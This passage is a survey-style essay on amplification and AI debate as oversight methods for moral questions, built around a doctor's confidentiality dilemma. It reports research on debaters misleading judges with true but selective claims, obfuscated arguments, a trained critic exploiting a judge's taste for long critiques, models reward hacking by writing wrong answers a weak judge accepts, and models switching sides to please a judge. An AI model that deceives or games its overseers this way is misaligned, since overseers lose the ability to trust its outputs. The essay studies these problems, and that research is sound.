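A checker may not notice that an argument lacks key evidence. Under one setting of its cut-offs, Ought's method accepted nine false claims, and the judges had made this mistake in eight of those cases. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of the politics. The reviewer cared instead about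 the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review and no sentence in the review described it.

H can try to fill such gaps by asking X what else to ask. The guide mentions this option, which treats "What is a good way to decompose this question?" as another question to answer. This should help when H is tired or doesn't know much about medicine. It helps less when H and X have the same blind spot. For example, neither may think to ask whether the name on a résumé is affecting their judgment of a job candidate.

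Another remedy is a fixed list of questions that people prepare in advance. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, says that such lists suit tasks with a known procedure and let designers add checks for weaknesses that a model may not recognise in itself. A hospital could require every confidentiality case to include the question of what the patient agreed to. The survey cautions that a fixed list can't adapt to the particular input, and a missing question is most likely to matter in an unusual case. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the instructions by type of task and requiring the model to include the step that determines the answer. That works for spotting deception, where the deciding question is already known, but finding that question is a large part of the doctor's problem.

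The guide presents debate as a response to this weakness, because a debate follows a single path through the tree, and the two debaters, not the human, choose that path.

### Judgements that depend on the whole case

Some philosophers would object even to a tree with no missing questions. Moral particularists, probably the best known of whom is Jonathan Dancy, hold that the same consideration can support an action in one case and count against it in another, depending on the rest of the case. For example, a patient's wish for secrecy is normally a reason to stay silent. But suppose this patient is fighting the sister over an inheritance and hopes she will fall ill. The wish for secrecy is then a reason to warn her. If a copy of X is asked how much a patient's wish should count but isn't told about the inheritance, it will give a generally sensible answer that is wrong for this case.

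Amplification makes this kind of mistake more likely when it limits what each participant sees. Christiano and colleagues want the method to handle material too long for one person to read, such as a hundred-page design document. They hope that H can split questions until each piece depends only on isolated facts. In their experiments, H′ never saw the full material. A particularist would reply that a moral question may not split into such pieces.

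Ought ran into a related problem with film reviews. One reviewer described a woman who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and then has a stranger in a bar spoil the book she is reading. No single sentence is much evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Under the same cut-offs, the method rejected 12 true claims, six of them because the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree. Context could also cancel evidence that looked strong by itself. For example, two quotations called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which suggested they were high-school students, but details scattered through the review showed that they were older. Ought expected larger trees to help but had not yet tested them.

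Splitting a moral question makes it little easier to judge if every subquestion comes with the whole case. Sending the whole case is the obvious reply to the particularist, and it is easy for the doctor's case, which would fit on a page or two. But each copy then has to judge the whole case to answer its own part.

H could also ask how the considerations affect one another, such as whether the patient's motive changes how much the wish for secrecy counts. That would catch the inheritance case. But nine considerations form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, so H would have to guess which combinations matter and might again fail to ask the right question.

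Particularism may exaggerate how much considerations vary. A patient's wish for secrecy supports silence in almost every consultation, and few patients hope a relative will fall ill. If the same consideration unpredictably supported different answers in different cases, doctors could learn very little from experience, and models very little from training cases. A designer who accepts this can split moral questions into smaller ones in ordinary cases and look for signs that a case is unusual.

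A more cautious approach uses the tree only to gather facts and leaves the moral judgement to H, who reads all the answers and considers the case as a whole. A particularist could accept this approach. It still corrects the doctor's mistake about screening, but it leaves the reflex towards confidentiality unchanged, and H applies that reflex to better information.

### Weights lost on the way up

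Even when each leaf has a good answer, H may not know how much weight to give each one. Suppose one copy of X says that breaking a confidence is a serious wrong, and another says that the sister faces a serious risk. Each copy answered alone, so "serious" may not mean the same thing in both answers. Scores out of ten have the same problem, because one copy's 7 may be another's 5. H could instead ask a single copy whether it is worse to break this confidence or to leave a woman unaware that she has an even chance of carrying the mutation. That puts both on one scale, but it is almost the same question the doctor started with.

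Changing the rule for combining answers can also change the result, even when the answers stay the same. Ought took one set of judgements and tried three settings for how low a rating had to be before the method rejected a claim. With one setting, 90% of the claims the method accepted were true, compared with only 60% for each of the other two.

Ought's rule of rejecting a claim for its weakest step suits an argument in which every step must hold. But a moral decision usually involves weighing considerations, and the doctor could still have good reason to warn the sister if one consideration were weak and the others strong. Averaging the scores can give a decisive answer too little weight. If the answer at one leaf is that the sister has already had the test and doesn't carry the mutation, the doctor has no reason to warn her, whatever the other answers are, yet an average would count that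 leaf as one score among 27.

Combining answers can also hide mistakes in the subtasks. On some of the science questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of 0.9 or more, sent none of them to a person, and still reached the wrong final answer, which the combining step could not catch. Xu and colleagues propose asking people how confident they are in each answer and giving uncertain answers less weight. This would help with a leaf about the odds of inheriting a mutation, but would probably help less with the leaf about breaking confidentiality, because people who answer from reflex are often very sure.

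## Having two AI systems argue before a human judge

Debate adds an opponent who reviews the doctor's choice of subquestions, which nobody does in amplification. The opponent wins by finding something the other side got wrong or left out.

### The rules

*AI safety via debate* sets out a game for two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
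3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Truth isn't enough, because Alice could tell the doctor many true things about genetics that have no bearing on whether to warn the sister. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that when the question is what someone should do, a good debate has to cover why actions are good, which brings in ethics and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true). So the judge already has to make a moral judgement to decide which statement is most useful.

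Each AI system chooses which answer to defend. Unlike a lawyer, who may have to defend a weak case, Bob can give the same answer as Alice if that answer is more likely to win.

The design rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth is the best strategy, because an opponent can expose any lie and win. Irving and colleagues also hoped that ordinary training methods would find this strategy, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Researchers were still testing the claim with human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

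### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

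The full case for a destination includes every possible argument, every reply, and every reply to those, which is more than any judge could read. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the value of an opening move depends on all the games that could follow it. One game between strong players is still evidence about that move, because each player chose the best replies available. Similarly, if Alaska had a fatal flaw, a strong Bob would have mentioned it.

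This reasoning fails if Bob is too weak. Irving's example is a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world with exactly one. Alice says there are none, and Bob can win only by finding that swan. In the doctor's case, Bob might have to find a sentence in a consent form that the patient signed before the test.

Debate and amplification explore much the same tree of subquestions. In amplification, a human splits the question and the model answers every part. In debate, Bob points to the part that Alice most likely got wrong, and the two systems argue only about that part. A debate therefore follows a single path through an amplification tree. If a strong Bob can't find a false answer anywhere, the answers off the path are probably right too. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes also compared the two methods using the example of planning a trip.

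Besides helping with questions the human wouldn't think to ask, debate can be much shorter than amplification. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best of a thousand, because Bob will name a better one if Alice doesn't name the best. An amplification tree that splits the list in half each time needs ten levels. Debate loses this advantage if the designer of an amplification system also trains the questioner to look for mistakes.

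Irving and colleagues also proved that debate between perfect players lets a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of computation decide any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the same judge could check only answers that come with a short proof. The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

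A later theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), measures how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly. It also concerns questions with a definite yes or no answer. It addresses the judge's limited time, which is a different problem from having wrong reflexes about confidentiality.

### A debate about the sister

Suppose Alice says the doctor should warn the sister, and Bob says the doctor should stay silent. Alice points out that the sister has an even chance of carrying the mutation and that screening would probably catch a tumour early. Bob accepts this, but says the patient took the test believing the result would remain private. Alice produces the consent form, which allows the clinic to contact relatives at risk. Bob replies that before signing, the patient asked the doctor to tell nobody in the family and the doctor promised, which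 the doctor's notes confirm.

Alice can't deny the promise, so she can only argue that preventing a cancer matters more than keeping the promise. Bob says it doesn't, and the judge has to decide.

The debaters could have made other arguments. The table shows an invented version of the game in which Alice chooses an answer, Bob chooses one of two attacks, and Alice chooses one of two replies. The last column shows the chance that the judge then sides with Alice.

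| Alice's answer | Bob's attack | Alice's reply | Alice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her | Other patients will avoid genetic tests | The clinic can explain its policy before each test | 70% |
| | | Few patients would ever hear about it | 55% |
| | The doctor promised | A promise doesn't cover serious harm to someone else | 60% |
| | | The patient will forgive the doctor | 25% |
| Stay silent | She may die of a cancer that screening would catch | The doctor can keep urging the patient to tell her | 45% |
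| | | She can ask for a test herself | 20% |
| | The patient is only embarrassed | Nobody needs a good reason for privacy | 65% |
| | | The patient fears something worse than embarrassment | 50% |

We can solve the game by starting with the last move, where Alice will always choose the better reply. Knowing this, Bob picks the attack that leaves Alice with the lower chance. If Alice says to warn the sister, Bob brings up the promise, which leaves Alice with a 60% chance instead of 70%. If Alice says to stay silent, Bob brings up the cancer, which leaves Alice with 45% instead of 65%. So Alice opens by saying that the doctor should warn the sister.

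The judge hears only one of the eight possible debates, but the other seven affect which one the judge hears. Bob doesn't mention other patients because Alice has a strong reply to that point. A weaker Bob might raise it anyway, and Alice's chance of winning would rise to 70% even though the case for warning hadn't changed. Even with perfect play, the 60% is only the chance of persuading this judge, which may differ from the chance that warning the sister is right.

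Now suppose the judge has a strong reflex about promises, so Alice's best reply on that point succeeds 35% of the time instead of 60%. Warning the sister gives Alice only a 35% chance of winning, and silence still gives her 45%, so she opens with silence. The medical facts are the same and both debaters play perfectly, but the judge's moral reaction at the end of one line of argument has reversed the answer. A user who asks the trained system for its opening answer would see only "stay silent".

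### Where a moral debate ends

Irving described an informal debate about quantum computers in which a debater who gave a false definition would have lost at once, because the opponent could point to Wikipedia. He and his colleagues also proposed a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog until they disagree about a single pixel, which either can reveal. The dispute over the consent form ended the same way, because the judge could read the form.

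No document shows whether preventing a probable cancer matters more than keeping a promise. If Bob says that it doesn't, Alice can only disagree and ask the judge to do the same. It is hard to say what the central claim means here, because it compares how hard it is to lie with how hard it is to refute a lie, and Bob's statement may not be a lie.

*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on experiments with human debaters, changed the rules so that the debaters argue about which of two answers is better, because it is often unclear whether a statement counts as true. The judge then doesn't have to decide whether moral claims can be true, but still needs some idea of what makes an answer better. For the earlier experiments in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for physics puzzles with clearly one right answer for anybody who understood the problem. Several promising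 puzzles failed this test because the team found a reasonable case for a different answer while preparing the dishonest side. The doctor's question may fail it too, however carefully someone words it.

A defender of debate can reply that success means reflective endorsement, not finding a moral fact independent of people. On this view, the debate has to end by asking someone for a judgement, and the judge's reaction to the promise is the right thing to record, provided the debate has first brought out the facts and comparisons that might change it. But training rewards the debaters for getting the reaction they argued for, whether or not they brought out those facts and comparisons.

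### What a debater can still check

Much of the disagreement about whether to warn the sister is about facts the judge needs before making the final moral judgement. If Bob says that patients will avoid genetic tests once clinics start warning relatives, Alice can ask for evidence. If Bob has little, a judge who favoured silence for that reason may change sides without changing any moral view.

Alice can also test whether Bob's position is consistent. Suppose Bob says that a doctor must never break a promise of secrecy, and Alice asks about a patient who has confided a plan to poison a coworker. Bob could tailor the answer to the current argument. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced a rule called cross-examination, which lets Alice put the question to a copy of Bob saved just after the original statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate. If it says that the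 doctor should warn the coworker, Alice can point out that this contradicts Bob's "never". If it says that the doctor should keep quiet, Bob has to defend a view that few judges share.

The rule was meant for ambiguous terms in physics, where a dishonest debater could claim to have meant whatever was convenient. It should help at least as much with a phrase like "serious harm". But an inconsistency shows only that a debater has to change part of their position. Bob could allow an exception for intended harm and still say that the doctor should keep the secret from the sister. Alice would then have to argue that the difference between a poisoner and a mutation doesn't matter, which is another judgement nobody can look up. Bob would also be consistent if he accepted silence even about the poisoner.

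Alice can also point out a bias, such as sympathy for whoever is in the consulting room. Alice can test for this by asking what the judge would say if the sister were the doctor's patient and the person with the mutation were a stranger. Most judges would agree that who is in the room shouldn't matter. However, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

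A debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false. In the physics debates, the dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made true claims that led to the wrong answer. Bob might do this by making the whole debate about when doctors may betray their patients. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round about whether the claims made so far support the answer. Alice can choose to debate that question instead of any single claim.

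### Arguments too large to check

Sometimes a debater knows that the opponent's answer is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. In their example, a quick test shows that a number hundreds of digits long has factors, but doesn't find them. One debater, Alice, argues that the number has no factors because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The other debater, Bob, knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. Some encryption is secure only because nobody can do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would cause trouble in a real debate, but they found that people could build similar arguments about ordinary physics puzzles.

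The debater builds such an argument by picking a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process on the subclaim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

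If an argument has forty steps and one is false, a judge who checks a step at random will find the mistake 2.5% of the time. The judge can't reject a long argument just because someone suspects an error, since honest arguments can also be long and can also fail if one step is false.

The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake. Real debaters can't always find it, and they can't write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when broken into steps a human can judge.

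A debater can use the same tactic on the factual side of a moral question. Bob could defend silence with forty claims about families, insurers and future patients. A doctor whose clinic has warned relatives for years may be sure that patients keep coming for tests but unable to say which of Bob's claims is wrong.

Purely moral arguments can go wrong in a similar way. Philosophers sometimes encounter a series of plausible steps that leads to a conclusion almost nobody accepts, and they reject the conclusion before finding the mistake. Under the debate rules, Alice would lose if she rejected the conclusion without identifying a mistake. There may be no single false step to find if every step is slightly overstated.

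### An opponent who only has to be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

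Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if Alice correctly says whether Bob's probability was too high or too low. In every round except the last, the error is any mismatch between the probability Bob gave a claim and the new probabilities Bob gives the claims beneath it. In the last round, it is the difference between Bob's probability and the human's verdict. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice can make up earlier losses once Bob's mistake is exposed.

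Suppose Alice's argument has forty subclaims and neither system knows which one is false. Bob can give each a 97.5% probability of being true. Any subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 2.5 percentage points and Alice gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed minimum reward on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all the subclaims correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. The smaller ρ is, the less the argument depends on any few subclaims. They also prove that, even without these conditions, an honest Bob with only comparable computing power can limit the average reward, over many questions, of an Alice who often gives wrong answers.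 An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

The protocol rejects a correct argument if Alice can't find a stable way to make it, even when both systems can identify the answer as right. Each claim must also have few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 134 million for nine.

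*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice again splits the claim. Bob then either picks a subclaim to debate or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most published papers support it. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of them do, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from her two-thirds and finds a misdescribed paper a quarter of the time (1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4), so ten picks would expose her about 94% of the time. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, she may have misdescribed only one of the 50, and ten picks would find it only about 18% of the time. Bob is therefore allowed to object that the claim is too sensitive.

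Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

### Do these guarantees apply to moral claims?

Both protocols are easy to apply to moral questions in one respect, because they treat the human's verdict on a leaf question as correct. Nobody has to explain what makes it true that a promise matters less than a cancer. Bob's probability becomes a forecast of what the human would say, and Alice can answer the subclaims by predicting the same thing. A language model might learn to do this without any access to moral truth.

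The same assumption makes the guarantee much weaker. If the human condemns every broken promise by reflex, the protocol will count whatever follows from that reflex as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems they still hope to solve. The black-box result also suggests examining how judges reach their verdicts, for instance by asking the same judge about the poisoner as well as the sister.

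Stability is harder to achieve when a moral question is close. Suppose nine considerations count equally, and five favour warning the sister. Changing any one of those five would reverse the majority, so ρ is 5. If the judge's verdict on each consideration has a 10% chance of differing from what the judge would say after reflection, the conclusion could be wrong up to 50% of the time. If all nine favour warning her, five would have to change to reverse the majority, so ρ is 9/5 and the upper limit falls to 18%. These limits help only with occasional errors, not with a reflex that affects the same consideration every time.

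Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that holds only if many fuzzy judgements are all right. That seems sensible for moral questions too, since a verdict that the same judge would reverse on another day is poor training data. But a doctor who has to act can't wait if the protocol rejects both answers, so someone has to decide in advance what happens when neither side can make a stable case.

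### Many considerations, one line of argument

Considerations rarely deserve equal weight, and a debate that follows only one may never compare it with the others. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater should summarise all the evidence and the other should challenge any part of the summary. Alice might give preventing a cancer +6, letting the sister decide for herself +3, the promise −5 and the effect on future patients −2. The total is +2, so the doctor should warn the sister. Bob could argue that the promise deserves −8, which would make the total −1, and the rest of the debate would be about the promise's score.

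Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general. It would fail if one consideration changed how much another counted, as one did in the inheritance dispute.

Small exaggerations are a problem even when addition is the right method. Suppose the correct scores are +5, +2, −6 and −3, which add up to −2, so the doctor should stay silent. Alice has shifted each score by one point in favour of warning. If Bob corrects one of them, the total falls only from +2 to +1, which still favours warning. The original rules let Bob win by exposing any single flaw, but no judge can reliably tell whether preventing a cancer deserves 5 points or 6.

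That rule is awkward for moral questions in any case. Suppose Bob defends silence with a moving point about the promise and an exaggerated claim about future patients, and Alice exposes the exaggeration. Under the rules Alice should win, even though the promise alone might justify silence. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to side with Bob anyway because the moving point still feels convincing, so they suggest instructing judges about the rule. They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. Bob could then present the claim about future patients as a minor one and rely mainly on the promise, but the judge would still have to decide how to weigh the promise against the cancer.

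## What experiments have found about debate

A judge may change sides after hearing Alice and Bob argue about the sister, but there is no known answer to check the new verdict against. Most researchers have therefore tested debate on questions that do have known answers, so they can count how often the judge is right. Some of these questions are more like the doctor's than others.

### Digits and hidden stories

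The 2018 experiment in *AI safety via debate* used software in every role. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player claimed the true digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. These results depended on the liar having to name a digit at the start. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

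Neither player could show the judge a false pixel. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar rule to text. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates.

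The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies, which also ran longer than the debates. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an argument or a quotation. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the consultant had obscured the evidence. Greater skill would presumably make the first kind of mistake rarer and the second more common. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, though, debate did no better than consultancy.

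*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, had better results with language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Human judges in that study were right up to 88% of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues.

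### When the judge can see everything

A debater who can quote from a story the judge hasn't read may help mostly by finding the right passage. The consent form in the doctor's case is like that passage. But once the debaters agree on the facts, the judge knows as much as they do. Experiments in which the judge sees everything the debaters see are closer to this situation, and their results are less encouraging.

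*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned side. It consistently beat a judge answering alone only where the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

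In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for an answer it rejected.

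The researchers tried five pairings of debater and judge. They scored each judge on how well it recognised right and wrong solutions, giving equal weight to each. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Most of the gain came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

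The pattern comes from only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether it holds where no program can check the answer. It might not hold in the doctor's case, because a judge can check whether Bob has misread the consent form but not whether he gives the promise too much weight. It is also unclear what would make Alice a better judge of promises than the doctor.

### Training models by debate

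Most of these experiments only tested whether hearing a debate helps a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a behavior known as reward hacking, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

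In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% in the baseline, and stayed near that level instead of falling as training continued. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and a model trained with the answer key, which reached 77.3%. Weakening the judge further made reward hacking set in faster, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

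The critic found its own way to exploit the judge, which favoured long critiques. In early runs it wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from making more careful arguments. They think training by debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players.

The debate training did not use the answer key, but the researchers could use it to see what the training was doing. On moral questions, a designer would still notice a critic that won every debate. They would find it much harder to notice one that had learned to exploit the judge's sympathy for whoever is in the consulting room, because without an answer key they could not see accuracy fall as the reward rose.

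### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the science-fiction study had almost no opinion beforehand. In 91% of debates, their initial confidence in either answer was within five points of 50%. A doctor with a strong reflex about confidentiality starts out leaning strongly toward one answer.

Rahman and colleagues therefore chose a subject that strongly divided people. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether factual claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. Participants answered, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and answered again. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, who again argued for a randomly assigned side. The team collected 448 sessions of each kind.

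Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views ended 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate raised sceptical judges' accuracy from 62.0% to 69.0%, about as much as it did for mainstream judges. The difference was smaller for sceptics because consultancy also made them more accurate, while it left mainstream judges less accurate than before.

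The table shows outcomes for the mainstream judges as a share of all their sessions. The last two rows follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Judge's answer | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 55.6% | 40.5% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Wrong before, right after | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Wrong before and after | 20.3% | 21.1% |

Debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers equally often. Debate did better in this group only because it misled fewer judges who had started with the right answer. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of about 60% of the mainstream judges who had started with the right one, since no opponent was there to object. But an opponent also made it harder to correct judges who were wrong. A consultant arguing for the right answer corrected 78% of the mainstream judges who had started with the wrong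 one, while a debate corrected about 43%. A judge couldn't choose to hear only from correct consultants, though, without already being able to tell which answer was right.

Debate was also less likely to correct judges who were more confident in their initial wrong answer. It corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence. This is discouraging for a method meant to correct moral reflexes, because people often feel sure of those reflexes.

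The study is weaker evidence about deep disagreement than its subject suggests. Before debate, sceptics were right about 62% of the claims and mainstream judges about 64%, so a person's general view of COVID-19 barely predicted mistakes on these claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* addressed this by using questions on which a false general belief would lead people to a false answer. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge 1970s American policy on them.

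The team ran five experiments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. About half the judges in each experiment began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their improvement might have happened anyway.

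The team also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Other judges read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about another aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges whose question matched the debate, but the plausible range of 49% to 67% included the rate expected from guessing. Similarly, a debate that persuades a doctor to warn this sister might not change the doctor's verdict on a brother with a different inherited disease.

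Language models are unreliable substitutes for these judges. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. The team then instructed models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, so debate seems to have strengthened its error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

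Rahman and colleagues had a much better result with AI judges. When they gave GPT-4o their participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. A designer who wants to save human time by using a judge model would therefore have to test that model on the kind of question it will judge.

### Moral questions before an AI judge

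*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions without an answer key. The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion, and kept the 145 on which four language models didn't change their answers when the question was reworded. The four models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the judge. The researchers couldn't measure accuracy, so they looked at which debaters won and why.

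The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it. Its verdicts agreed about 85% of the time across repeated debates on the same question, compared with 78% for consultancy. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly following its own prior opinion. That would be a problem for debate, which can correct the judge's reflexes only if arguments can change its mind. However, they didn't record the judge's opinion before each debate. Some of the dilemmas were also fairly clear-cut, and a good judge should favour the better case whoever presents it.

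Speaking order affected the verdicts too. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in every pairing except one. If Bob, who argues for silence, always spoke last in the debate about the sister, his side would gain an advantage unrelated to confidentiality. Designers can avoid this by having both sides write at the same time.

When models could choose which side to defend, they often switched to the side the judge would prefer if the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own opinion. In one case, the model put duty above retribution, and the judge was described as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. Models switched much less often when they had no description. If Alice and Bob both know that the doctor prizes confidentiality, both may argue for silence, and the doctor will never hear the case for warning the sister. The experiment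 doesn't show whether switching helps a debater win, because the actual judge was told to stay objective and not to play the character.

The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. I find this only weakly reassuring, because a sincere debater can still be wrong. The debaters and the judge may also share many moral opinions because of similar training, and a sincere debater would then usually be arguing for what the judge already believes. Oddly, another AI that compared single arguments without seeing the debates rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

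### Models that discuss dilemmas with each other

Some researchers remove the judge and let several models talk until they reach a group verdict. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), by Keshmirian and colleagues, compared groups of models with single models on moral dilemmas. After six rounds of discussion, the groups were more willing to approve of breaking a moral rule for a better overall outcome. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, would tend to agree. The shift appeared in six language models, so it probably doesn't come from any one model's training data.

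Groups of people shift in a similar way, but apparently for different reasons. Earlier research explains the human shift partly by the attention groups give to shared values and consequences, but these explanations mostly failed for the models. Some models seemed to become more impartial between the people affected, while others changed in how much they preferred acting to doing nothing.

In the doctor's case, a shift like this would favour breaking the promise to prevent a cancer. That would be an improvement if the doctor's attachment to the promise is a misfiring heuristic, but it would make the models worse if a promise binds even when breaking it would do more good. The experiment can't settle this, because no human judged the verdicts and there was no answer key. A designer who let models discuss moral questions to produce training data would adopt the shift without anyone having decided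 it was right.

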